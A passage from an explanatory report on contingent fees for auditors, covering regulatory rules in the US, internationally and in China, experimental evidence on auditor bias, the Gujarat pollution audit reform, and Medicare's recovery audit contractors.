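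The exception for tax returns shows that the ban extends beyond auditing. A CPA who prepares a return works for the taxpayer, but the tax agency relies on the figures and examines only some returns. A preparer who keeps a share of each refund gains from every doubtful claim that nobody checks. In the Medicare example, by contrast, the federal government can examine the claim before paying it and has good reason to do so.

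### Why the argument for contingent fees works for advice but not for audits

Contingent fees have advantages for people who need advice. Suppose a small company has a 50% chance of recovering $400,000 in overpaid charges, and pursuing the claim would cost an adviser $60,000 in staff time. If the company pays for that time by the hour, it gains $140,000 on average but has an even chance of losing $60,000, which it may not have. If the adviser instead takes 30% of whatever is recovered, the company still gains $140,000 on average and can't lose money. The adviser receives $120,000 half the time, or $60,000 on average, which covers its cost. It would want somewhat more for taking the risk, but a firm with dozens of such claims can bear that risk more easily than one small client.

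A client can also learn from an adviser's willingness to work for a share of the proceeds. Such an adviser presumably thinks the claim is good, whereas one on an hourly rate earns the same from a hopeless claim. The client can also compare the percentages that rival firms quote without guessing how many hours each will take. The FTC wanted to protect these benefits of open competition.

All three advantages depend on the client wanting the result and someone else deciding whether to grant it. The government, for example, can refuse the Medicare refund. When an auditor signs an audit report, no one else independently checks the result, because that is supposed to be the auditor's job.

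A success fee makes an audit easier to buy for a client short of cash. But the auditor must judge whether the client can stay in business over the coming year. If the client can pay only once a bank has lent it money, and the bank won't lend without a clean opinion, the auditor's pay depends on that judgement. Payment in stages eases the burden without this problem, although an audit firm that waits too long for its money is in effect lending to its client. The international code treats overdue fees as a separate self-interest threat.

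An adviser who shares the client's risk works harder to win the claim, which is what the client wants. Sharing the risk in an audit does not help the lenders who read the report either, because the auditor gains from a favourable report, as the client does, while the lenders bear the losses if it is wrong. The fee is also of little use to lenders as a signal, since an auditor who agrees to be paid only on a pass shows that it expects to give one before it has done the work.

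Price competition could even favour lenient auditors. If two firms each need to earn $100,000 per audit on average, and each quotes a single price to all applicants, payable only on a pass, then a firm that passes 95% of its applicants can quote about $105,000, but one that passes half of them must quote $200,000. A sound company that expects to satisfy either firm will choose the lenient one because it is cheaper. If fees were due whatever the result, both firms could quote $100,000, and the lenient firm would have no price advantage, though a company might still prefer it for other reasons.

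Contingent pay may not always ruin an audit. Some of the economic models favour paying auditors for detecting false statements, which would not reward leniency. The accounting bans make no exception for such fees, because their definitions refer to a "result" without specifying whether it is favourable or unfavourable.

### Fees that a court or public authority sets

All five rules exempt fees that a court or public authority sets. In an example from New Jersey's NJCPA, a judge awards a CPA a fee for work in a legal proceeding. The award isn't a contingent fee, so the CPA may still audit the same client.

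The SEC reasoned, in words its chief accountant later quoted, that a court or agency acts in the public interest. If it sets the fee, the auditor and client are less likely to come to share a financial interest. They can't bargain over a percentage, and the auditor can't raise the fee by pleasing the client.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a fee set by a public authority can still depend on the result. A judge could award a larger fee because the client won the case, and the auditor would then gain from the client's success even without any agreement between them. The PCAOB's definition exempts a fee only if a public authority fixed the amount and the amount does not depend on a finding or result. Under the SEC's wording, it is enough that a court or authority fixed the fee.

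In tax matters, the AICPA and SEC rules also allow fees that depend on "the results of judicial proceedings or the findings of governmental agencies". The SEC copied these words from the AICPA in 2000. Within four years, accounting firms and the SEC's staff openly disagreed about what the words meant.

### The dispute over tax "findings"

A tax agency rarely sets an accountant's fee, but it does decide how much tax the client owes. If the fee is a percentage of the tax saved, that decision changes how much the client pays the accountant. Some accounting firms took this to mean that the agency had, in effect, set the fee. Accounting Today's *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole* (2004) describes the argument as one about tax preparation, in which the final charge would depend on whether the government accepted, rejected or revised the accountant's work.

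Accounting firms charged audit clients a percentage of what their tax advice saved, which for large corporations could run to millions of dollars, according to *SEC Accountant Strips Auditors of Tax Fees* (2004). At the time, the Internal Revenue Service (the federal tax agency) and the US Attorney's Office were also investigating firms over tax shelters, schemes for reducing a client's tax bill.

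Bruce Webb, who chaired the AICPA's ethics committee, argued the profession's case in a letter to Douglas Carmichael of the PCAOB on 30 April 2004. Webb thought that because the SEC had adopted the AICPA's wording, the AICPA's interpretation should also apply. Under that interpretation, a fee counted as based on an agency's findings if the accountant could show that, when agreeing the fee, they had "a reasonable expectation" that an agency would give the client's case substantive consideration.

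This argument from borrowed language is fairly strong, because a regulator that copies a professional body's exception might be expected to know how the profession applies it. But the interpretation protects auditors' independence poorly. A scheme that pushes the tax law to its limits is more likely to attract an agency's attention than a routine deduction, so the test would have been easiest to meet for the most aggressive schemes, which are also among the hardest for an auditor to judge impartially.

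The SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, rejected Webb's view in a letter of 21 May 2004. He noted that the AICPA's interpretation appeared in neither the Commission's rule nor the release that introduced it. According to the release, the exception was meant to avoid a "mutual financial interest" between auditor and client. So it applied only if a court or agency set the fee instead of the auditor and client. It didn't cover an agreed 30% share of a tax saving, however closely an agency later examined the saving.

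Nicolaisen argued that a possible challenge from the tax agency made matters worse, although firms might have said that the agency's review at least discourages inflated claims. Suppose a firm's advice saves a client $10 million in tax and earns the firm $3 million. If the agency disallows half the saving, the client loses $5 million and the firm loses $1.5 million. Before that happens, the same firm has to decide, as auditor, whether the accounts should treat part of the saving as doubtful. If it says $5 million is doubtful, it admits that half its own fee is doubtful too. A written doubt could also help the agency if it ever obtained the auditor's papers. The prospect of a challenge therefore gives both the client and the auditor a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in the scheme.

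Nicolaisen's letter explained how the SEC's staff read the rule but didn't change the disputed wording. The PCAOB then adopted its own rule, Rule 3521, on 26 July 2005. The SEC put it out for comment in March 2006 and approved it on 19 April. The PCAOB's definition of a contingent fee closely follows the SEC's, but it omits the disputed exception for court results and agency findings in tax matters. Because auditors must satisfy both regulators, a firm under the PCAOB's authority can't rely on the SEC's exception to charge an audit client a share of a tax saving.

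The PCAOB adopted related rules at the same time. Under Rule 3522, an auditor loses its independence if it promotes a tax-avoidance transaction that it recommended to the client, unless the tax treatment is more likely than not to be lawful. This applies even if the fee is fixed. For tax work that remains legal, Rule 3524 requires the firm to tell the client's audit committee in writing about the scope, the fee structure and any side letters before the committee approves the work. Seeing the side letters helps the committee spot a success fee hidden outside the main contract. In July 2026, the PCAOB's page for *ET Section 191 Ethics Rulings on Independence, Integrity, and Objectivity* still listed Rule 3521 among the board's independence rules.

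The AICPA kept its own exception, so an accountant who audits a private company outside the SEC's and PCAOB's authority can still, in some cases, charge that company a fee based on a tax agency's findings. The conflict Nicolaisen described also arises at private companies, because a bank that lends to one relies on its tax figure too. The difference in rules therefore seems to reflect who has authority over the auditor more than any difference in risk.

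### Sustainability reports and Chinese stock listings

The IESBA has since extended its approach beyond financial accounts. Many companies now publish reports on matters such as their greenhouse gas emissions, and pay outside firms to check these reports. In January 2025 the IESBA issued ethics standards for this work, which apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Like the audit rules, they bar a firm from charging a contingent fee for checking a report and limit the contingent fees it can charge the same client for other services.

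The international code already barred contingent fees for assurance engagements in general. The new standards make a larger change by covering anyone who does this work, including engineers and environmental consultants who have never belonged to an accounting body. The IESBA can't compel them to comply, so the effect will depend on whether governments and regulators adopt the standards.

The temptation here is the same as in a financial audit. Suppose a company's loan becomes $1 million a year cheaper if its emissions fall by 10%, and it offers the firm that checks its emissions a tenth of the saving. Emissions figures involve many estimates, especially for suppliers that don't measure their own. If the company reports a fall of 10.2%, the firm needs only to favour the client slightly on a few of those estimates to collect $100,000.

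In China, the government has focused on fees that depend on a stock market listing. According to China Daily's *New guidelines quality-booster for capital intermediary services* (2024), some securities firms and accountants tied their fees to the success of a client's share offering, ignored faults in the client's business, and helped it disguise poor results to meet the listing conditions. The article is a comment piece in a state-run newspaper and gives no cases or figures, so it is better evidence of the government's reasons than of how often such fees caused fraud.

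China's justice and finance ministries and its securities regulator published draft rules on 16 August 2024. Yicai Global's *China to Ban Local Govts From Rewarding Firms for Going Public* reported that accounting firms could not tie their audit fees to the result of the offering. They had to base their fees on the workload and resources needed, and could collect them in stages as the work progressed. The China Daily article argued that a steadier income would make intermediaries more willing to press the "pause button" on companies that don't meet the requirements. This is plausible if the stages follow the auditor's work, but an instalment that falls due when the stock exchange approves the listing is still a success fee.

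The draft also tried to stop the parties from restoring the bonus later. It barred intermediaries from charging anything beyond the fees in the contract, raising their prices temporarily or changing the fee through a supplementary agreement. This is stricter than the SEC's approach to "value added" payments, because it leaves no obvious room for a voluntary bonus.

The draft went beyond the Western rules by also barring local governments from rewarding a company or its intermediaries for a stock market listing. Chinese cities had long paid companies to go public. In 2013, a development zone in Beijing offered 4 million yuan (about $560,000 at the 2024 exchange rate) at each of four steps towards a mainland listing, according to Yicai Global. A ban limited to what the client pays could miss a city's bonus to the auditor, which would create the same incentive to approve weak accounts.

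China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the final rules as Decree No. 798 in January 2025, and they took effect the following month. The rules keep the ban on audit fees that depend on the listing and still allow payment in stages.

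## What do experiments show about who pays an auditor and how?

Accounting rules ban contingent audit fees, and firms that break the ban are unlikely to disclose it, so researchers can't compare large samples of audits done for contingent fees and flat fees. Most of the evidence comes instead from studies of related incentives, such as who hires the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

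### Two attempts to test payment by result

The closest match to a contingent fee comes from an undergraduate honours project. Dawson and Reisch (2016), in *The Objectivity of Accountants' Judgments*, asked accounting students to imagine a wholesaler suing its insurer over stock destroyed in a fire. Each side hires an accountant to estimate the stock's value. The records allow any figure from about $3.0 million to $10.7 million, depending on which past profit margin the accountant uses. Ponemon (1995) used the same story and found that the wholesaler's accountants gave significantly higher estimates than the others and the insurer's accountants gave significantly lower ones.

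Dawson and Reisch also varied the fee. Some students read that they would earn a fixed sum, while others read that they would earn a percentage of the estimate if they worked for the wholesaler, or of the money saved if they worked for the insurer.

| Average estimate | Wholesaler's accountants | Insurer's accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $6.15 million | $6.45 million |
| Contingent fee | $6.47 million | $6.06 million |

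Under the contingent fee, both averages shifted in the direction the fee rewarded, but neither the fee nor the client made a statistically significant difference, so chance could easily explain the pattern. Only 119 of the 222 students gave usable answers. A control group, whose members imagined that a court had appointed them, averaged $5.75 million, lower than all four partisan groups, although a neutral expert should fall between the two sides. Dawson and Reisch see the result as a hopeful sign for future accountants' objectivity. They also say that many students may not have understood the calculation, which seems to me a better explanation of the erratic numbers.

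Everyone who works on a stock market listing may hope to gain from its success. Chan, Mo and Zhang (2021) studied audits of companies about to list in China. Companies that paid unusually high audit fees tended to manipulate their business activities more before the listing and perform worse financially after it. Chan and colleagues infer that some auditors were willing to cooperate with owners who wanted the listing. They may be right, but a company with something to hide also takes longer to audit, so it would pay more even at an ordinary hourly rate.

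American evidence points the other way. In *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) examined accruals, the adjustments that separate reported profit from cash received. Large positive accruals can be a sign of inflated profit. In the audited accounts before a listing, accruals were negative, and lower than in the years after it. Venkataraman and colleagues found little support for the idea that auditors let companies inflate profits to raise the offering price, even though auditors earned more for listing work. A high listing fee is therefore weak evidence of a compromised audit. Neither study observed an explicit success fee.

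### Do auditors believe their own biased judgements?

Some psychologists doubt that auditors form an honest estimate of the risk before deciding what to report, as the threshold model earlier in this report assumed they do. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that pressure to please a client builds up gradually and that most professionals don't notice how far it has shifted their conclusions. They call this process "moral seduction". If they are right, an auditor's sincere assurance that a fee had no effect is very weak evidence that it had none.

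Three experiments tested this idea. The first, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms five short accounting problems that had no clear solution under US accounting rules. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. In one problem, a sporting goods shop sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted the whole $1.28 million from them as income for the current year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who might buy a stake in the company.

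The company's auditors accepted its accounting 29% of the time, while the investor's advisers accepted it 21% of the time. The gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The auditors' and advisers' own valuations also leaned towards whoever had hired them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

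This is a modest effect, but the client existed only on paper and no money was at stake. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment had no neutral group, so the effect could have arisen because the company's auditors were lenient or because the investor's advisers were unusually cautious.

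The first experiment also can't distinguish an auditor who knowingly goes easy on a client from one who has come to agree with the client. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two in a second experiment. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Each group negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle, and all four members read the same background report. The buyer and the seller each valued the company, their agents publicly endorsed or corrected the valuations, and the two sides then bargained over the price.

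Each agent also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of that. Agents who had exaggerated deliberately could earn the $3 by writing down what they really thought, but those who had persuaded themselves of the client's view could not.

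In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap of $7.8 million is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. When the agents were asked how much their role had affected their valuations, the sellers' agents said it had added $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents said it had taken off $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about an eighth of the gap.

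Moore and colleagues suggest that after people argue one side, that side's arguments come to mind more easily. The client's number probably mattered too, since each agent had seen it first and the agents' private figures tended to follow it. The gap between the two sides remained significant after the researchers controlled for that number.

### What the way of paying changed

The second experiment also compared three ways of paying the agents, one of which was a genuine contingent fee:

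- A fixed $9.
- $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million that the final price moved in the client's favour. A sale at $14 million would earn the seller's agent $10 in all.
- $3 plus a reward of up to $10, which the client could give or withhold afterwards. This imitates an auditor's hope of future business.

The agents leaned towards their clients under all three arrangements, including the fixed fee, and the differences between the arrangements were not significant. Moore and colleagues had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased in private.

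Payment had a clearer effect on what agents said in public. About half of those on fixed or contingent pay endorsed the client's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for a reward did. The rest of that group suggested revisions, and two-thirds of the revisions pushed the client towards a more extreme price. Apparently these agents thought they would be rewarded for being more partisan than the client.

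Contingent fees may still affect private judgement. The experiment had only 56 agents, split across three kinds of pay and two sides of the deal, which left about nine in each combination, too few to detect anything but a big difference. The contingent fee was also only 50 cents per $1 million, against a $3 reward for accuracy. The finding about fixed fees is stronger because it rests on a bias that did appear. Agents with nothing to gain from a high or low price still favoured the side they worked for.

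In the third experiment, another 112 people played the same game. Every agent now received a flat $9, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. The private valuations again differed between the two sides, by $5.2 million, or about one standard deviation. Getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients showed less bias, $1.4 million on average against $3.5 million for the others, but chance could explain that difference too.

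The agents in the third experiment were also far too confident. When offered the chance to bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, 57% did, but only 25% of the agents' figures were that close.

### Students, sanctions and other objections

One objection is that the volunteers, whose average age was in the early twenties, were not auditors. They had no licence or reputation to lose and no lawsuits to fear. Moore and colleagues consider the lack of punishment perhaps the most serious threat to applying their results outside the laboratory. They cite economists, including Antle, who think that lawsuits and outside accountability could be enough to keep auditors honest.

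They reply that a distant, unlikely punishment probably doesn't cancel out the immediate, certain reward for pleasing a client. They also argue that punishment deters people from doing what they know is wrong, which is little help against a bias they can't see.

The second part matters more for contingent fees. In the earlier model, an auditor with no bonus fails a system when the chance of a deficiency is above 20%. If an unbiased reading of the evidence would put that chance at 30%, but the auditor has absorbed the client's view and puts it at 15%, the auditor passes the system without feeling that they are taking a risk. Heavier liability could still prevent this, but it would again lead the auditor to fail more sound systems.

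Even so, none of the three experiments included a penalty, so they can't show how much of the bias would remain with one. The first used professionals and found a much smaller effect than the other two. That might be because of the professionals' training, or just because the task was different.

Another objection is that an agent who had just told a client that the company was worth $20 million might have written down a similar figure in private to avoid feeling like a hypocrite. Moore and colleagues answer that working professionals have even more reason to stay consistent with what they have said in public. This is a good reason to expect bias in practice, but it does not show that the private figures measure only belief. The agents also knew that they were somewhat biased, rating the influence of their role at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. The safest conclusion is that partisan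 judgement persists even when valuations are private and accuracy earns a small payment, whether or not the bias is wholly unconscious.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on real auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

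Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

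Everyone involved told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the prices support this. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. Duflo and colleagues also note that a plant could shop for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on what the report said. To that extent the old system allowed contingent fees, although the researchers had no record of how often plants agreed to them.

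The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, 233 plants entered the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
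- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check.
- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks, half of the total, received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

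Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants in the old system. The contrast was greatest for particulates, the fine dust and soot from a boiler's chimney.

| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
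| New system: just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, 56% of the re-checked readings across all pollutants met the legal standards. The share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher.

Very low readings were rarer in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks, and invented numbers explain this better than plants cleaning up for the audit. A plant that had cleaned up for the day should sometimes have produced a very low reading, whereas an auditor who wants to pass a plant cheaply and without attracting attention will write down a figure just under the limit. Some of the gap between the reports and the re-checks could still be real, because the plants knew the date of the audit in advance but not the date of the re-check.

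Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a plant's reading as within the limit, a fall of about 80%. The average gap between reported and re-measured pollution shrank by about 70%. Some false reporting remained, as the last row of the table shows.

To check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, using the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked in both systems in the second year. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. When the researchers compared reports with re-checks, the within-firm difference was smaller and less certain, but in the same direction. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it truthfully depended on the terms they worked under.

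About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the old system contribute a lot to the estimate. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

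The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. That fits the behavior of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful audit therefore put only the dirtiest plants at serious risk of punishment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

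### How much of the improvement came from payment?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of each change, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. A plant that no longer pays its auditor but still chooses one can pick somebody lenient. An auditor who gets a higher flat fee but faces no re-checks can still invent the readings, as before.

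Reported pollution was higher in the new system than in the old one from the start of the first year, before auditors were paid for accuracy, so some combination of random assignment, central payment and re-checks must have had an effect. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the new system rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus itself mattered, but it was introduced throughout the new system at the same time, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped, because among plants in the old system, reports were more accurate if one of the auditor's other clients had recently had a re-check.

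Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Extra income also can't explain why one firm reported differently at different plants in the same year.

Bazerman and Loewenstein had argued before the experiment that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to be impartial. Duflo and colleagues saw their reform as testing whether better incentives could overcome such ties, and to a large extent they did. I don't think this refutes the laboratory work. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample is being dishonest, not unconsciously biased, and money and inspections work well against that sort of dishonesty. They may work less well where an auditor has to judge an ambiguous case and an engineer can't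 check the answer by taking a measurement ten days later.

### When the payer changes and little else does

In global supply chains, auditors check whether factories follow the codes of conduct that brands set for their suppliers, and either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) compared audits paid for by each and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Their data cover nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, according to a summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021).

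A conflict of interest would produce this result, and the sample is far larger than in any of the experiments. But nobody assigned the payer at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run or may have prepared more carefully, and so have fewer violations to find. In the same study, auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or were all men. The number of violations in a report therefore depends on the auditors as well as on conditions in the factory.

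Two experiments in South Korea come closer to isolating parts of the Gujarat reform. *Audit fees via an indirect payment channel and professional skepticism* (2018) tested having an intermediary collect the fee from the client and pass it to the auditor. Among Big Four auditors and professional analysts, indirect payment was associated with more professional scepticism, the questioning attitude auditors are supposed to bring to a client's claims. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* examined a different arrangement, in which the Korean regulator chooses the auditor for certain companies. Given a hypothetical case about whether an asset had lost value, auditors chosen by the regulator agreed with one another more, and the results suggest they may have been less tolerant of aggressive accounting. Both findings fit the view that payment and choice each matter,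 but they are based on responses to a survey or a hypothetical case, not on finished audits.

### Which studies come nearest to a contingent fee?

The studies below are ranked by how directly the auditor's pay depended on the result. Ranking them by quality of evidence would nearly reverse the order. The top two found no significant effect of contingent pay, but both were too small to rule one out. The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence, but it removed several bad incentives together, and payment for a favourable report was only one of them.

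| Study | What pay depended on | Main difference from a contingent audit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Reisch | The accountant's own estimate | Students imagined the fee, and acted as experts in a lawsuit |
| Moore and colleagues, second experiment | The price at which the company sold | The agents were advisers, and the sums were small |
| Duflo and colleagues | In the old system, possibly the content of the report, as well as the plant's future custom | Nobody recorded the terms of payment, and the reform changed several things at once |
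| Chan and colleagues; Venkataraman and colleagues | Possibly the client's success in listing | Neither study observed a success fee |
| Short and colleagues | Not the result, but the supplier sometimes paid | Suppliers that paid may have differed from the others |
| *Audit fees via an indirect payment channel and professional skepticism* | Not the result; only the route of the payment changed | The auditors answered questions instead of doing an audit |
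| Moore and colleagues, first and third experiments; *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* | Not the result; the studies varied the client, the relationship or who chose the auditor | Payment was not part of the test |

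## Is it better to pay auditors for the faults they find?

A bonus for a pass discourages an auditor from looking for faults, so one remedy is to pay for each fault found instead. Feess and Nell's model and Mahieux's model both support payments of this kind, but in both models an auditor never reports a fault that isn't there. Real auditors sometimes raise false alarms, and paying them for each fault gives them a reason to raise more.

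### What a bounty does to the search

Suppose a company hires a reviewer to look for faults in a system. The reviewer has 30 leads, and each costs $2,000 in staff time to investigate. Ten of the leads have a 50% chance of being a real fault, ten have a 25% chance, and ten have a 10% chance. If the reviewer earns a flat fee and faces no penalty for missing anything, the reviewer has no financial reason to investigate any of them.

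With a bounty of $10,000 per fault, a lead is worth investigating if it has more than a 20% chance of revealing a fault, so the reviewer investigates 20 leads and finds 7.5 faults on average. Raising the bounty to $25,000 makes the other ten leads worthwhile too, but they yield only one more fault on average, and the company's expected bill rises from $75,000 to $212,500.

Now suppose an investigation is inconclusive, and the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault is real. The company accepts every report of a real fault, but it can't check everything thoroughly, so it also accepts half of the mistaken reports. Reporting the doubtful fault therefore has a 60% chance of earning $10,000. A reviewer who cares only about money will report it, even though the report is probably mistaken. To prevent this, the company would have to charge the reviewer more than $15,000 for each rejected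 report.

The same pressure appears in the threshold model, where an auditor with no bonus fails any system with more than a 20% chance of being deficient. A $50,000 payment for failing a system would lower that threshold to 10%, and a $100,000 payment would lead the auditor to fail every system.

A bounty also affects which faults the reviewer looks for. In one week, the reviewer could either find ten billing mistakes that cost the company $1,000 each, or look for a design flaw that would cost it $5 million, with a 20% chance of finding it. At $10,000 per fault, the reviewer would earn $100,000 from the billing mistakes and an average of $2,000 from looking for the design flaw, although the second search is worth 100 times as much to the company. Paying 10% of the loss avoided would correct this, since the reviewer would earn $1,000 from the billing mistakes and $100,000 on average from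 looking for the design flaw. But someone has to estimate the loss, which is easy for a billing mistake and hard for an accident that hasn't happened.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

The largest well-documented test of this approach is in Medicare, whose traditional programme pays more than a billion claims a year from hospitals, doctors and suppliers. Staff and contractors of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, manually review fewer than 0.3% of the claims, according to CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*.

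Recovery Audit Contractors are private firms that re-examine claims Medicare has already paid. CMS tried them in six states from 2005 to 2008 and then extended the program nationwide. Medicare had always paid its administrative contractors a fixed annual budget, but Congress required contingency fees for these firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare’s Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*. Critics said this would encourage the firms to deny claims aggressively.

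By law, the fee can come only from money that the firms recover. In 2016 it was between 10.4% and 14.4% of the amount corrected for most claims, and between 15.4% and 18.9% for medical equipment. The firms also earn a fee when they find that Medicare paid a provider too little, so they have some reason to look for underpayments as well as overpayments.

CMS's *Appendices* to its report for the 2022 fiscal year show where the money went:

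| Fiscal year 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Overpayments collected | 464.74 |
| Underpayments repaid to providers | −41.94 |
| Overturned at the first level of appeal | −115.70 |
| Contractors' fees | −72.94 |
| CMS's administration costs | −13.42 |
| Returned to Medicare | 220.74 |

The scheme pays for itself, although these accounts leave out providers' own costs and the money they win back at later appeals. In 2016, 43% of hospitals reported spending more than $10,000 on dealing with the contractors, according to RevCycleIntelligence. The returns also vary widely. LaPointe reports that the net amount returned to Medicare fell from about $1.6 billion in 2014 to about $142 million in 2015.

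In the 2024 fiscal year, the contractors identified $486.64 million in overpayments and recovered $382.21 million, according to CMS's *Report to Congress on the Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs*. Those amounts are small compared with the estimated $28.8 billion of improper payments in the traditional programme in 2025, a figure reported in *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

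### How often were the contractors wrong?

A provider that disagrees with a contractor can appeal first to the company that processes Medicare's claims, then a separate contractor, then an administrative law judge, and then an appeals board. The 2022 decisions were as follows.

| Level of appeal | Decisions | Fully or partly in the provider's favour |
|---|---|---|
| First: claims processor | 57,466 | 42% |
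| Second: independent contractor | 12,444 | 36% |
| Third: administrative law judge | 8,764 | 30% |
| Fourth: appeals board | 18 | 0% |

CMS also hires an independent firm to check samples of the contractors' decisions, and in 2022 the firm scored them between 96.8% and 98.9% for accuracy. These scores are compatible with the figures on appeals, which seem to confirm the critics' fears, because providers don't appeal at random and presumably appeal most often when they expect to win. CMS has also argued that a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the contractor misjudged the original bill, because a provider can correct the bill or add missing documents during the appeal.

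That is a fair point about some reversals, but we don't know how many. The reversal rate for hospital claims under Part A, which covers inpatient care, rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, according to HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018). The true rate of false alarms probably lies between what the accuracy scores and the appeals suggest. The appeal figures don't include wrong denials that nobody appealed.

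### Making the contractors repay their fees

CMS has gradually made false alarms less profitable. Under a 2005 contract from the trial, which CapEdge reproduces, a firm had to repay its fee if the provider won at the first level of appeal, but could keep it if the provider won only at a later level. By 2016, a firm had to repay the fee if the provider won at any level.

Making the firm repay its fee removes the reward for a wrongful denial only when the provider appeals and wins. Suppose a firm earns $1,200 for denying a claim, providers appeal half of all wrongful denials, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The firm keeps its fee on 60% of wrongful denials, so each one is worth $720 on average, before the cost of the review. To bring that to zero, CMS would have to charge the firm a further $1,800 for every reversal.

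CMS also tried to delay the fee until after the second level of appeal. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the delay broke government contracting rules because it was inconsistent with customary commercial practice (AHA, *RAC contract provision would violate federal law, appeals court rules*, 2015). CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), which sets the terms for the contracts it awarded that April, nevertheless includes a similar delay. A firm can't invoice for a claim until the provider has lost, at least in part, at the second level or has failed to appeal in time.

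The 2025 terms include two rewards for being right. CMS expects the firm to be at least 95% accurate in independent checks, and adds 0.2 percentage points to its fee for each point above that. It also expects the firm to win at least 90% of first-level appeals, and adds 0.1 percentage points for each point above that. The second target is ambitious, because only about half of the first-level decisions in 2022 went against the provider.

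These rewards are small. A perfect accuracy score would raise a 15% fee to 16%. Reviewing a claim within six months of payment adds 1.5 percentage points, however accurate the firm is. CMS has a good reason to want recent claims reviewed, since an early correction is more likely to change how a provider bills. But a firm choosing between rechecking a case and moving on to a newer one has more to gain from moving on.

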